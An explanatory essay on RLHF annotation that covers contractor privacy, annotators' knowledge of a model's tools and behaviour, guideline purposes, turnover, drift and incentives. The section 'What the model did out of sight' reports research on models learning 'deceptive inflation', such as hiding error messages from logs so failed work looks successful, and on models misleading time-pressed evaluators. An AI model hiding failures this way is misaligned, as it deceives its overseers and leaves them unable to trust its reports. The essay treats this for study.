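Hiding usernames from contractors may not satisfy European law. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, cites a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in a different case, *EDPS v SRB*. The court held that an organization's duty to tell people who will receive their data arises when it collects the data, whether or not the recipient can identify anyone. On Constantin's reading, OpenAI must still tell users about the contractors. In the United States, two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of misleading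 them about their privacy, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

### What the model can do

An annotator who doesn't know which tools the model had can't always tell a correct answer from a guess. Suppose a user asks whether the pharmacy on Hill Street is open. Response A is "Yes, until nine tonight." Response B says the chatbot can't check current opening hours and suggests calling. If the model has just searched the web, A is right and B leaves out an answer the model could have given. If the model has no access to live information, A is a guess and B is honest. The leaked Lily documents don't even specify which OpenAI model the contractors are training, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*.

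Annotators need to know a model's skill as much as its tools. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly, and much worse for one that sometimes swerves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the short road saves time worth 10 points and a fall loses 1,000. An annotator who expects one fall in 1,000 trips values the cliff road at 10 − 1, or 9 points, and prefers it. If the trained car falls once in 50 trips, the road is worth 10 − 20, or −10 points, and her label, which would be right for a safer car, rewards the wrong choice.

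Most methods for learning from preferences assume that annotators judge only what they see in a clip, or judge each action as if the agent will behave perfectly afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues propose that annotators instead judge each action by how well they expect this particular agent to behave. To test this, they recruited 259 people through Prolific and randomly divided them into three groups. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving.

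People who had seen the crash favored the cautious clips more than people who had seen good driving. The difference was small but statistically significant (p = 0.015). If we drew one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the less cautious one. Neither group differed detectably from the people who had watched no video.

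This evidence is only suggestive. The researchers dropped 113 participants who failed attention and confidence checks, and analyzed only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. Watching a crash may also make people more cautious, whatever they believe about the car. But participants who saw the crash described the car's abilities less favorably, which fits the researchers' explanation.

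The researchers used a simulation to measure how much annotators' mistaken beliefs hurt training. An agent crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 200 points, losing one point for each step and 200 if it fell off a cliff. Simulated annotators compared its routes under different assumptions about how often it would move at random. The table shows the agent's average score after training, with the assumption that matched its true behavior in bold.

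| Annotators assumed | Agent never random | Agent random 10% of the time | Agent random 30% of the time | Agent random 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never random | **7.92** | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| Random 10% of the time | 3.49 | **1.47** | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| Random 30% of the time | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| Random 50% of the time | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

Annotators with accurate beliefs about the agent usually got the best result, but not always. When the agent moved at random 10% of the time, annotators who assumed it never did trained a better agent than those who knew the truth. Annotators who expected a perfect agent to move at random half the time cut its score by more than half.

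Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on the loss from misjudgements in a simplified setting, where annotators compare single steps and label them without random error. If an annotator misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before it. With γ at 0.9, the limit is ten times the misjudgement. They recommend telling annotators about a model's known limitations or regularly showing them its latest behavior, but add that annotators may need some technical knowledge to use this information.

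### What the model did out of sight

Annotators can also be wrong about what a model has already done. Chatbots now search the web, run commands and edit files, and an annotator may see only a short account of the result. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes an assistant that installs software and can divert error messages away from the log. An annotator who sees a log without errors can't tell whether nothing went wrong or the assistant hid a failure.

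Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 10 points. A visible failure is worth −2, because the user can fix it, and a hidden failure is worth −5. If the annotator thinks there is an 80% chance that a clean log means success, she values it at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5), or 7 points, and prefers it to a visible failure. If the clean log hides a failure, she has rewarded the worse result. She would make the same choice whenever she thought the chance of success was above 20%.

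Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when training leads a model to make its work look better than it is. They call it overjustification when a model gives up something of value to make a good impression, for example by cluttering a log with unnecessary detail to prove that the job went well. They prove that a model trained to look as good as possible to an annotator who can't see everything it does either behaves as well as it could or shows at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the annotator, and it allows unlimited comparisons, so buying more labels can't solve the problem.

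The proof assumes that the annotator forms a belief from what she sees and chooses accordingly, with only the randomness of the Bradley–Terry formula. Lang and colleagues regard this as an optimistic picture of human judgement. They show that the problem would disappear if she knew exactly how the model behaved and reasoned perfectly, because she would then know how often clean logs hid failures. But training changes the model. If the model learns to hide more errors, a clean log becomes weaker evidence of success, but an annotator who isn't told this will trust clean logs as much as before.

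A developer that knew what its annotators believed could correct for those beliefs. In some cases this would recover the true value of every outcome, but in others the labels would fit several sets of values equally well. Working more closely with annotators would only partly help. A researcher can open a full log that a contractor's screen doesn't show, but she may not have time to read thousands of lines either. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, trained models misled readers and programmers who were short of time, which suggests that the danger is real.

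### Why a guideline exists

Suppose a guideline limits answers to 60 words, and a user asks for the next trains to the airport. Response A is a 50-word table, and Response B gives the same times in 65 words of plain sentences. If the limit exists because a watch screen cuts off anything longer, A is better. If it exists because the assistant reads its answers aloud and long ones are tiresome, B is better, since a table is hard to follow by ear. An annotator who knows only the rule will choose A in both cases.

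Annotators on Project Lily could misapply one of its rules if they don't know its purpose. Tom's Hardware reports that they accept "I found some information" but mark down "as a chef, I like to..." The rule is probably there to stop the chatbot from claiming experiences it hasn't had. But if a user asks for a speech to give at the opening of her restaurant, "as a chef, I like to..." may be what she needs. Annotators who have memorized the forbidden phrases without understanding the rule's purpose may not make an exception for her speech.

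When guidelines don't explain their purpose, annotators rely on the examples provided and may copy features the guidelines' author never meant to require. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied this in 14 datasets of test questions for language models. Researchers had given crowdworkers instructions with a few sample questions and asked them to write more. On average, 73% of a dataset's sample questions shared one simple word pattern, and 61% of the questions crowdworkers wrote had the same pattern. The table shows three of the datasets.

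| Dataset | Skill the questions test | Pattern | Share of sample questions | Share of crowdworkers' questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO (one part) | Knowing how long events last | "How long..." | 100% | 88% |
| DROP | Reasoning with numbers | "How many" yards, points, years and so on | 70% | 63% |
| Quoref | Working out whom or what a word refers to | "What is the name..." and variants | 36% | 57–60% |

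Some of this overlap would have happened anyway, since there are only so many natural ways to ask how long something lasts. The stronger evidence is that the patterns became much less common when Parmar and colleagues gave crowdworkers the MC-TACO and Quoref instructions without any sample questions. Adding more samples doesn't necessarily fix the problem, because crowdworkers exaggerated the pattern even in some datasets that used relatively many samples.

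The copying also affected the models, which learned the author's habits along with the intended skill, or instead of it. The researchers trained models only on questions with the pattern and tested them on questions with and without it. On DROP, the score fell from 75.7 to 31.8 when the pattern was missing. Across the datasets, smaller models scored about a quarter lower without the pattern and larger ones about 8% lower.

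These crowdworkers wrote questions rather than choosing between responses, so the figures don't carry over directly to preference labels. The figures may apply better to the work expert brokers now sell, because experts also write prompts and rubrics from instructions. If a client's sample rubrics all award points for citing a source, experts may add that criterion to every rubric they write. This problem starts with whoever writes the instructions, not with the vendor, but a researcher who reads the work as it comes in can notice the pattern early and explain what she meant. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each annotator a different random selection of examples and checking for repeated patterns while the work is under way.

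Labeling companies can make it harder for annotators to ask about a guideline's purpose. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks at two companies whose annotators label images. They found that the interests and priorities of people higher up strongly shaped the annotators' work. Annotators received arbitrary categories from above, and the companies often treated assigning meaning to images as a purely technical matter. Annotators who see a category as a technical specification have little reason to ask why someone defined it that way.

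We can't tell from two image-labeling companies how often this happens in RLHF. A commissioning team that wants annotators to extend its own views, in Coyne's sense, may intend to impose its categories, but annotators can extend those views to new cases only if they understand what the team was trying to achieve. If the team wanted independent evidence instead, some of the agreement among annotators will reflect the categories it gave them.

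### What happened to the earlier labels

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has passed her driving test. Response A congratulates her with a party emoji, and Response B is the same without the emoji. Judged on this exchange alone, A is slightly warmer, and many annotators would choose it. But if earlier labels like this have led the model to put emojis in nearly every reply, including replies to people in mourning, the team now wants B. IBTimes Australia reports that Lily's contractors are trying to make ChatGPT use fewer emojis.

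Annotators judge pairs one at a time, so they can't see how training amplifies small biases. Each annotator may have expressed only a mild preference, and would probably object to how strongly the trained model exhibits it. The commissioning team sees the trained model and can change the guidelines, but a new rule against emojis may seem arbitrary to annotators who never saw the model overuse them.

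Dividing expert work among different people makes it harder for them to learn from results. 凤凰网 describes some workers writing rubrics, others grading those rubrics, and others using them to judge a chatbot's answers. A pharmacist who forgot to mention the kidneys in her rubric would find out quickly if she saw a bad answer earn full marks. If someone else applies the rubric on another project, she may repeat the omission in the next fifty rubrics she writes. Annotators can learn from the results only if somebody passes them back while the annotators are still working there.

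Stiennon and colleagues gave new annotators feedback of this kind during training, though their study can't show how much it helped by itself.

Vendors and developers sometimes withhold feedback deliberately. On some OpenAI projects, people who check contractors' work must not reveal why they suspect someone of using AI, because that would make cheating easier to hide, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. The reasoning is sound, but the rule leaves honest annotators unable to correct a false suspicion. Withholding feedback may also weaken the motive to work carefully. One anonymous contractor, who admitted to sometimes choosing responses at random or picking the worst on purpose, was unsure how much difference it made, though this is a single account and could be an excuse.

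### Code names and unnamed clients

Some of these gaps exist because developers want them. Dzieza found that projects had code names and that managers called the developer only "the client". Workers who discovered the client's identity could not tell anyone, not even colleagues. Under one Mercor agreement, workers could describe their work only in general terms, as providing expertise in some field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. Workers were so afraid of accidentally breaking the rules that they invented new code names for projects that already had them, such as when they called a project named "Raven" "Poe" on public forums.

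As a result, workers often guessed about their projects. One man, whom Dzieza calls Ernest, marked to the millisecond when people in recordings started and stopped speaking. He thought he was helping a chatbot hold more natural conversations, but he didn't know. Other workers tried to estimate a project's size from the number in their team's name.

Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A stream of training tasks shows what a company is building and what its models still can't do. Vendors also work for competing companies. Mercor's clients have included both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to extracts from Dzieza's feature in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*. A contractor could easily work for one and then the other. Meta stopped working with Mercor in April 2026 after a data breach, IBTimes Australia reports.

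Confidentiality also protects users by keeping contractors from discussing the private conversations they have read. When privacy campaigners filed complaints about the tracking of workers on Outlier, Scale AI replied that its tools partly serve to protect confidential information, according to Clubic's *L'américain Scale AI est accusé de surveiller les contractuels français*. A sociologist quoted in the article argued that the system survives only through a deliberate lack of transparency.

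Hiding the client's name can improve the labels, because an annotator who knows which company made a response may judge the company instead of the response. Ziegler and colleagues had a similar worry about publishing their own ratings of models they had built.

But these reasons don't justify keeping everything secret. Annotators rarely need the client's name to judge which response is better, but they often need to know the user's purpose, the model's tools and the reason for a word limit. A developer could tell them that many of the users are learning English, or that the model can't search the web, without identifying itself or any user. The conflict is harder to avoid when the useful fact is a trade secret. Annotators who know that an assistant will read its answers aloud can choose better responses, but they also learn that somebody is building a voice product, and some of them may soon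 work for a competitor.

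## What is lost when annotators come and go?

Annotators who stay on a project can learn some of what they weren't told at the start. They learn how the project lead settles hard cases and how the model tends to respond, and they come to apply the same standard as their colleagues. Much of this knowledge exists only in their heads and in old chat messages, so the project loses it when they leave.

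Suppose the guidelines for a medical chatbot tell annotators to reward answers that recommend seeing a doctor "where appropriate". In the first week, an annotator asks whether this applies when a user wants to know how long to wait between doses of paracetamol. The lead says no, because the answer is on the packet. In the third week, a user with liver disease asks the same question, and this time the lead says yes. After three months the team has learned a hundred rulings like these, but a newcomer starts with only the written guidelines.

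The lead could add every ruling to the guidelines, but newcomers would have to absorb a much longer document, and it wouldn't cover the next hard case. An annotator who has followed the rulings can often guess how the lead would decide that case, even if she couldn't state the principle. She also knows what mistakes this model tends to make. If it tends to invent journal articles, she looks up its citations, which a newcomer has no particular reason to doubt.

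Newcomers can learn some of this from colleagues, if the project lasts. In *I Work in Hollywood*, Fowler (2026) describes working on 20 contracts for five platforms in eight months. On the first, she writes, a man who had joined about a month before her explained what their employer expected, because the official account was "astonishingly vague". She had expected 20 hours a week for two months, but got about 10 hours a week for two weeks before the project ended without notice. The chat channels and shared documents disappeared within a couple of hours.

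### How projects and jobs end

The largest recent closure was Musen, a project that Mercor ran for Meta with about 5,000 annotators at its peak. On 11 November 2025, Mercor told annotators that Musen was ending because of "project scope changes", according to *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025). Business Insider reported that Mercor soon offered them similar work on a project called Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21. Several contractors had understood that Musen would run until the end of the year. Mercor called the reported information inaccurate without saying which part, and stressed that its work is temporary, according to *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*.

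Annotators who moved to Nova could take their experience with them. Wilkins reports in *AI Companies Are Treating Their Workers Like Human Garbage* that one told Business Insider the work was the same apart from the pay. But it is unclear how many accepted the offer.

Other projects end before anyone has time to learn much. Katya, the Mercor contractor in Dzieza's feature, had worked on her first project for two days when Mercor paused it, and some days later a manager announced that it was cancelled, 凤凰网 reports. Each task took several hours, so she could have finished only a few. Her third project was almost identical to the first, which may have let her use what she had learned. Mercor says it tries to give workers as much notice as possible, according to Longreads.

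Experienced annotators lose their jobs too. In August 2025, more than 200 contractors working on Google's AI products through GlobalLogic and other staffing companies were laid off without warning. HR Grapevine (2025) reports that one of them, who had joined in March 2024, was told only that the project was winding down. Some workers alleged that the dismissals were meant to silence protests over pay and conditions. Goreja (2025) reports in *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* that in 2023 Google had begun building a team of "super raters" with advanced degrees. Bianet describes a team of 30 at Yandex, the Russian search company, whose project ended by email after two years.

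AI companies that run their own annotation teams also have turnover. Elon Musk's xAI laid off at least 500 of the tutors who trained its chatbot Grok, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025). They made up about a third of its annotation team, and xAI planned to hire more specialists in fields such as medicine and finance, NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off 500 Employees Tasked With Training Grok* reports. xAI was giving up familiarity with Grok to gain subject knowledge. That could improve labels on medical questions but worsen labels for tone, which generalists had practiced judging.

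Sometimes an entire vendor closes. Sama, which once worked for Meta and OpenAI, is liquidating and blames lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*).

These cases show that work can end abruptly, but not how long a typical annotator stays. Counting departures can also exaggerate the loss. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) found that 657 of 2,674 Mechanical Turk workers produced 94.5% of the image descriptions in its study. Most of the others could have left without much effect on the dataset. When a project closes, however, the most productive workers leave too. Frequent closures also weaken the threat of dismissal, since even careful annotators may soon be out of work.

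### What a short stay costs

Suppose an annotator's accuracy rises evenly from 70% to 85% over her first 200 tasks and then stays there. If she leaves after 100 tasks, she has reached 77.5% and averaged about 74%. If she stays for 1,000 tasks, she averages 77.5% over the first 200 and 85% over the other 800, or 83.5% overall.

Learning costs each annotator about 15 correct labels (200 × 7.5%), whether she stays for 200 tasks or 2,000. For a stay of n tasks, where n is at least 200, her average accuracy in percent is therefore

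85 − 1,500 / n

The table applies this to a team that wants 100,000 labels. The last column uses the earlier rule for random errors, that the number of labels needed is proportional to the inverse square of the right answer's lead over 50%.

| Tasks per annotator | Average accuracy | Annotators needed for 100,000 labels | Labels needed to match the 1,000-task pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71.9% | 2,000 | 2.3 times as many |
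| 100 | 73.8% | 1,000 | 2.0 times as many |
| 200 | 77.5% | 500 | 1.5 times as many |
| 500 | 82.0% | 200 | 1.1 times as many |
| 1,000 | 83.5% | 100 | the same number |

Most of the benefit of retaining annotators comes from keeping them past the learning period, and keeping them much longer adds little. If newcomers all share a habit, such as favoring longer responses, until somebody corrects them, collecting more labels can't make up for their short stays.

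Rapid growth has the same effect as turnover. Bianet describes a project whose workforce tripled. If a settled team that is 85% accurate triples at once by adding newcomers who are 70% accurate, and everyone does the same amount of work, average accuracy falls to 75% even though nobody has left.

### Does practice improve the labels?

The example assumes that annotators improve with practice, and on some tasks they may not. Hata and colleagues studied Mechanical Turk workers who described images, wrote questions about them, or checked other workers' questions and answers. They analyzed only people who had done at least 100 tasks, and judged accuracy mostly by other workers' majority votes. Workers got faster over time, but their average accuracy barely changed, going from 97.9% to 96.6% on descriptions, from 88.4% to 87.5% on questions, and from 88.1% to 89.0% on checking. A worker's average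 accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their tasks with an average error of 3.4%.

On work like this, short-term annotators would do about as well as long-term ones, provided the buyer tested them first. But the tasks were easy to explain, and most people could do them well from the start. A worker deciding whether a caption fits a photograph has few rulings to learn.

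Annotators improve more on harder visual tasks. In a biomedical project described in *Annotating Ambiguous Images* (2023), annotators' F1 score, which combines the share of items they find with the share of their finds that are correct, rose by 6.8 points between training and the last three rounds. Software suggestions added 3.3 points in the first three rounds but only 0.4 in the last three. Good support may therefore make up for some of the experience newcomers lack. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) also found that accuracy tended to rise as people labeled more images.

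The study whose task most resembles the judgements used in RLHF is *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026). It had 25 people mark which of 20 manipulation techniques, such as flattery, appeared in AI-written dialogues aimed at adolescents. Each person labeled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch. Five people labeled each dialogue, so the repeated set contained 150 dialogues.

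The researchers used the early and late labels separately to teach language models the task. They scored each model on how closely its answers overlapped with the annotators', where 1 means it named exactly the same techniques. Given 30 labeled examples, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.521 with the early labels and 0.536 with the late ones. A smaller Llama model fine-tuned on the labels scored 0.268 with the early labels and 0.275 with the late ones.

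These gains are small, and practice may not explain all of them. The researchers answered the annotators' questions in a session after the first round, and the annotators had already seen the repeated dialogues once. The same 25 people also supplied the test answers between the two rounds. Late labels could match those answers better because the annotators had settled into habits, even wrong ones.

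Practice seemed to help experts more than the other groups. The psychologists and communication specialists listed an average of 2.28 consequences of giving in to the manipulation in the first round and 3.27 in the last. The average for teachers, parents and adolescents rose from 2.45 to 2.51. But every group became more certain, so an annotator's growing confidence is weak evidence that her labels are improving.

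No published study seems to have varied how often annotators were replaced and measured the effect on a trained model, so the claim that turnover makes models worse is an inference. It is fairly strong for work that depends on many rulings or on knowing how a model tends to behave, but weak for simple tasks that people do well on their first day.

### The same people, a different standard

A team can also lose its shared standard without losing any members. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative or neutral. All three were native speakers and had discussed their disagreements during training. Their agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of them also gave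 the same label several times in a row more often, which may mean they were paying less attention.

The time between labels predicted agreement best. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labeled within a minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The later batches stretched over weeks as tests and deadlines took up the students' time, so the study can't separate the effects of fatigue, workload and delay. Agreement of 0.98 is also surprisingly high for judgements of tone. The students couldn't see one another's labels, but they may have been working in the same room.

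An annotator's standards can also shift between sessions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked whether certain phrasings in research papers annoyed them. One marked 5.6% of the phrasings from a group of recent papers in the first batch and 10.0% in a second batch on a different day, although her rate was steady within each batch. Large changes within a session seem rarer, at least on easy work. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined 2,571 people who each labeled 200 small images, and found only 18 whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first half and the second.

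Researchers can't easily check whether RLHF annotators drift in the same way, because the most widely used datasets rarely include two ratings of the same output by the same person, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026).

### When a new workforce looks like a new model

A developer that changes annotators between model versions can mistake the change in people for a change in the model. Suppose that 20% of a chatbot's answers contain an invented citation. Experienced annotators catch 80% of these and approve everything else, so they approve 84% of answers. The vendor then closes the project and staffs the next one with newcomers, who catch only half. They approve 90% of the next version's answers, and the chatbot appears to have improved by 6 points although it invents citations as often as before. If the developer trains on the newcomers' labels, it will also penalize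 invented citations less.

Side-by-side comparisons are safer because the same person judges both versions at the same time. The study of annoying phrasings got similar protection by showing items in random order, so a change in an annotator's standard affected every group of papers about equally.

Even annotators recruited in the same way can differ from one month to the next. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024) used Prolific to hire people to find paraphrases in news interviews. Those who joined later passed fewer quality checks and took longer, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They now recruit everyone for a study at once, which a vendor that adds workers every week can't do.

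### What newcomers notice

New annotators can also improve a project. After months of reading one chatbot's answers, an annotator may stop noticing that they all open with a compliment, while a newcomer notices right away. Most of the chatbot's users haven't spent months reading its answers, so a newcomer's reaction may be closer to theirs. Keeping the same annotators helps a team that wants them to judge answers as it would, but it can make them less representative if the team wants to know how the public will react.

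People who write prompts can become repetitive as well. In Hata and colleagues' data, the share of distinct word pairs in workers' image descriptions fell from 82.4% at the start of their time on the task to 78.4% at the end. The descriptions stayed accurate, but a developer who wanted varied examples got slightly less variety from the same people.

Some departures raise the average quality of the work. In an experiment with 1,134 workers, Hata and colleagues varied how accurate work had to be for the researchers to accept it. Workers who fell below a high threshold tended to quit, while the others continued at their usual accuracy.

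Stable jobs don't guarantee good labeling either. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) found annotation companies that hired full-time staff and gave them benefits such as paid leave and insurance. But client managers handled the contact with buyers, who knew little about the annotators and dealt with them less than they might have on a crowd platform. A team like this can work together for years and agree on nearly every label, while sharing mistakes that the buyer would have corrected early on.

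## What do pay, deadlines and monitoring encourage annotators to do?

Even annotators who know the subject and have been on a project for months must decide how much care to give each item. One might open the journal article that a chatbot's answer cites, while another skims both answers and picks the one that looks better researched. If they choose the same answer, their submissions look the same. A vendor can easily measure how long annotators took and how many items they finished, but someone has to judge the items again to find out how carefully they worked. Pay and dismissal therefore tend to depend on what is easy to measure, and annotators adapt their work accordingly.

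### When does carelessness pay?

An annotator gains by cutting corners if

value of the time saved > chance of detection × earnings at risk

Suppose an annotator saves 12 minutes on each task by guessing instead of comparing carefully, and can use that time to earn $20 an hour. Each guess then gains her $4. If 5% of tasks are gold questions, which have a known answer, and she gets half of them wrong by guessing, she has a 2.5% chance of being caught on each task. If one failure ends her job, an annotator who always guesses lasts 40 tasks on average and gains $160. Guessing therefore earns her more unless losing the job would cost her more than $160.

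At $20 an hour, $160 is eight hours' pay. An annotator who expects three months of steady work would lose much more than that if dismissed, but one whose project may close on Friday might not. An annotator who could start on another platform tomorrow at $15 an hour would lose only $5 for each hour she would have worked, so being careful leaves her better off only if she expects more than 32 further hours at $20.

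Guessing is the crudest shortcut and the easiest to catch. The table compares it with two other shortcuts, using invented failure rates and assuming that each saves 12 minutes.

| Shortcut | Gold questions failed | Earnings at risk before care pays, 5% gold | Earnings at risk before care pays, 10% gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 50% | $160 | $80 |
| Pick the longer answer | 30% | $267 | $133 |
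| Ask a chatbot | 10% | $800 | $400 |

Gold questions discourage guessing more than they discourage the other shortcuts. This is a problem for the buyer because collecting more labels can make up for guesses, but not for the errors annotators share when they all pick the longer answer or ask the same chatbot.

Many annotators care about the work, though the formula assumes they care only about money. Mint quotes a lawyer who finds training AI rewarding, and a laid-off journalist who says critiquing AI-written news has improved his own writing. A spokeswoman for Mercor said many of its experts feel a responsibility to pass on what they know. People like these may work carefully even when nobody checks, if the job gives them time.

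### Does higher pay buy better work?

Early experiments on Mechanical Turk suggested that higher pay mostly increases how much work people do. Mason and Watts found in 2009 that workers offered more money completed more tasks but did not do them any better, and several other researchers got similar results. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues found a task on which higher pay did improve quality, and tried to explain why their result differed from the earlier ones.

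In one experiment, 1,000 workers were asked to correct the spelling in a short article containing 20 deliberately inserted typos. Everyone accepted the job for 50 cents and was then randomly assigned to a pay scheme. Some workers got no bonus, some got an extra dollar whatever they did, and some got the dollar only if they found 75% of the typos that other workers had found. Within each scheme, half the workers were also told that they would receive their 50 cents as long as they found at least one typo.

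Among workers without that guarantee, the unconditional one-dollar bonus and the bonus that depended on quality each raised the number of typos found by about 1.3. The guarantee lowered the number by 1.5 among workers with no bonus and by 1.3 among those with the unconditional bonus, but had no significant effect among those whose bonus depended on quality.

Fear of rejection could explain this pattern. Buyers on Mechanical Turk could refuse to pay for poor work, and a refusal also damaged the worker's approval rating. Nobody had told these workers how many typos were enough, so they looked for more to be safe, and guaranteed payment made that unnecessary. The unconditional dollar may have made them more careful because they thought they could lose it too, which raised the earnings at risk in the formula. Ho and colleagues suggest that Mason and Watts saw no such effect because they gave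 extra instructions, from which workers may have learned how much effort was expected.

Further experiments on the proofreading task showed that a wide range of quality thresholds worked, but only if the bonus was large enough. This may explain some of the contradictions in earlier research. One group offered 3 cents on top of 30 and saw little change. Another offered between 4 and 32 cents on top of 1 cent and found that the amount made no difference, perhaps because even 4 cents was enough to get workers' full effort. In a laboratory study, students who received a very small bonus for correct answers did worse than students who received none, possibly because the money weakened their pride or interest in doing well.

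Bonuses don't work on every task, however. Ho and colleagues compared four tasks and found that bonuses improved quality only where workers who spent longer did better. A commissioning team could test for this before paying for a bonus by checking whether slower annotators are more accurate on a trial batch. Opening a citation or running a program takes time, so a bonus might well encourage annotators to do it. But extra time won't help an annotator judge whether a dosage is safe if they know no pharmacology and can't look anything up.

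When bonuses work, tying them to quality costs less than paying everyone more, since only the people who reach the threshold collect. But the improvement in proofreading was modest, about 1.3 typos out of 20, and typos are easy to count. The quality of preference labels can't be measured by counting errors, so the obvious substitute is agreement with other annotators. In the study that offered 3-cent bonuses, only one of the four quality-linked schemes significantly changed performance, and it docked workers whose answers differed from other people's. Applied to preference labels, that scheme would pay an annotator to predict what her colleagues will choose. If she expects them to choose the longer answer, she would have a financial incentive to choose it too, even when she can see that it is wrong.

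### Why a preference is hard to reward

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works out how much checking a company must do before it can pay for careful judgement. In its model, an annotator judges a share η of items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. The coin flips shrink the better answer's lead to η times its original size, so at η = 0.8 a team would need about 1.6 times as many labels to compensate.

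The company can't observe η, but it can ask an expert to judge some of the same items and count how often the two match. The expected rate is

(1 + cη) / 2

where c is high if careful judges usually choose the same answer and low if the items are close calls. For a single pair, c = 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p and q are the chances that a careful annotator and the expert choose A.

On a clear pair, the expert and a careful annotator might each choose A 95% of the time, which makes c = 0.81. An annotator who is always careful matches the expert on 90.5% of such pairs, and one who flips a coin on a fifth of them matches on 82.4%. On a close pair, where the expert and a careful annotator each choose A 70% of the time, c is 0.16, and the match rates are 58% for the careful annotator and 56.4% for the one who sometimes flips a coin. To tell these two annotators apart with at most a 10% chance of error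 in either direction, the company would have to check about 115 clear pairs or about 6,300 close ones.

Liu and colleagues made similar estimates for four public preference datasets. On three of them, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs had an obvious winner. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week and the company wants a weekly assessment, an expert would have to redo several hundred of them. For that much money, the company could hire the experts to do the labeling, but it would then need a way to check their work.

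A cheaper method is to show annotators some items twice and see whether they give the same answer. Someone who guesses between two options will contradict herself half the time. If careful annotators repeat their answer 95% of the time, an otherwise careful annotator who guesses on a fifth of the items will repeat hers 86% of the time. The gap stays the same on close pairs if careful annotators remain as consistent on them, but they may not. The graduate students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study often gave scores that contradicted their own stated preferences.

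The method has a worse problem if careless annotators don't choose at random. Someone who always chooses the longer answer never contradicts herself, so a company that paid for consistency would give her the full bonus.

The form of payment also matters in this model. If a company pays a fixed bonus to annotators who score above a threshold, an annotator comfortably above it can take less care until she only just clears it, because extra care earns her almost nothing. Liu and colleagues prove that pay that rises steadily with the score works better when the company checks many labels. They compare each scheme with what the company could achieve if it could see effort directly. With n checked labels, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n when pay rises steadily, but only to 1/√(n log n) with a threshold bonus. To halve the shortfall, the company must check twice as many labels with steadily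 rising pay and nearly four times as many with a threshold bonus.

These results assume that annotators know their chances and weigh pay against effort, and the proofs do not show that real people respond this way. The results are still relevant to vendors, because threatening to remove annotators whose scores are too low is a threshold scheme.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested which kind of gold question best identifies careful annotators, using 90 people recruited through Prolific. Some gold questions told annotators what to choose ("Please select the first option"). Others looked like the rest of the work, and the researchers had picked them because a reward model was very confident about which answer people would prefer. The realistic questions worked better. The gap in accuracy on the other items between annotators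 who passed every gold question and those who failed at least one was wider with the realistic questions than with the explicit instructions.

A company could use such questions to decide who deserves a bonus. But the experiment compared types of question, not levels of pay, so it doesn't show whether a bonus would make annotators more careful. A chatbot can probably also correctly answer questions that are easy for a reward model, so annotators who use a chatbot would also get the bonus.

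### Time limits and tracking software

Paying by the hour removes the reward for rushing, and OpenAI paid its summary annotators this way in 2020. But an hourly rate rewards slowness, and a vendor can't tell from a finished rubric whether an author who claimed four hours worked for all four or only two. So vendors limit the time for each task and track what annotators do on their computers. A limit turns the hourly rate back into a fixed price, because an annotator who needs four hours for a task limited to three and a half isn't paid for the last half hour.

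Nearly everyone Josh Dzieza interviewed for The Verge's *You Could Be Next* said that as projects went on, vendors demanded more work in less time for less money, and replaced people who fell behind with new recruits, according to 凤凰网's translation. One of them, a retail expert on a Mercor project, had to invent requests that a model would fail, such as building a dashboard to manage inventory. Her time limit for each task fell from 8 hours to 5, and then to 3.5. Another worker, Katya, earned $8 an hour less on a later project than on her first, though the task was harder and she had no more time to do it.

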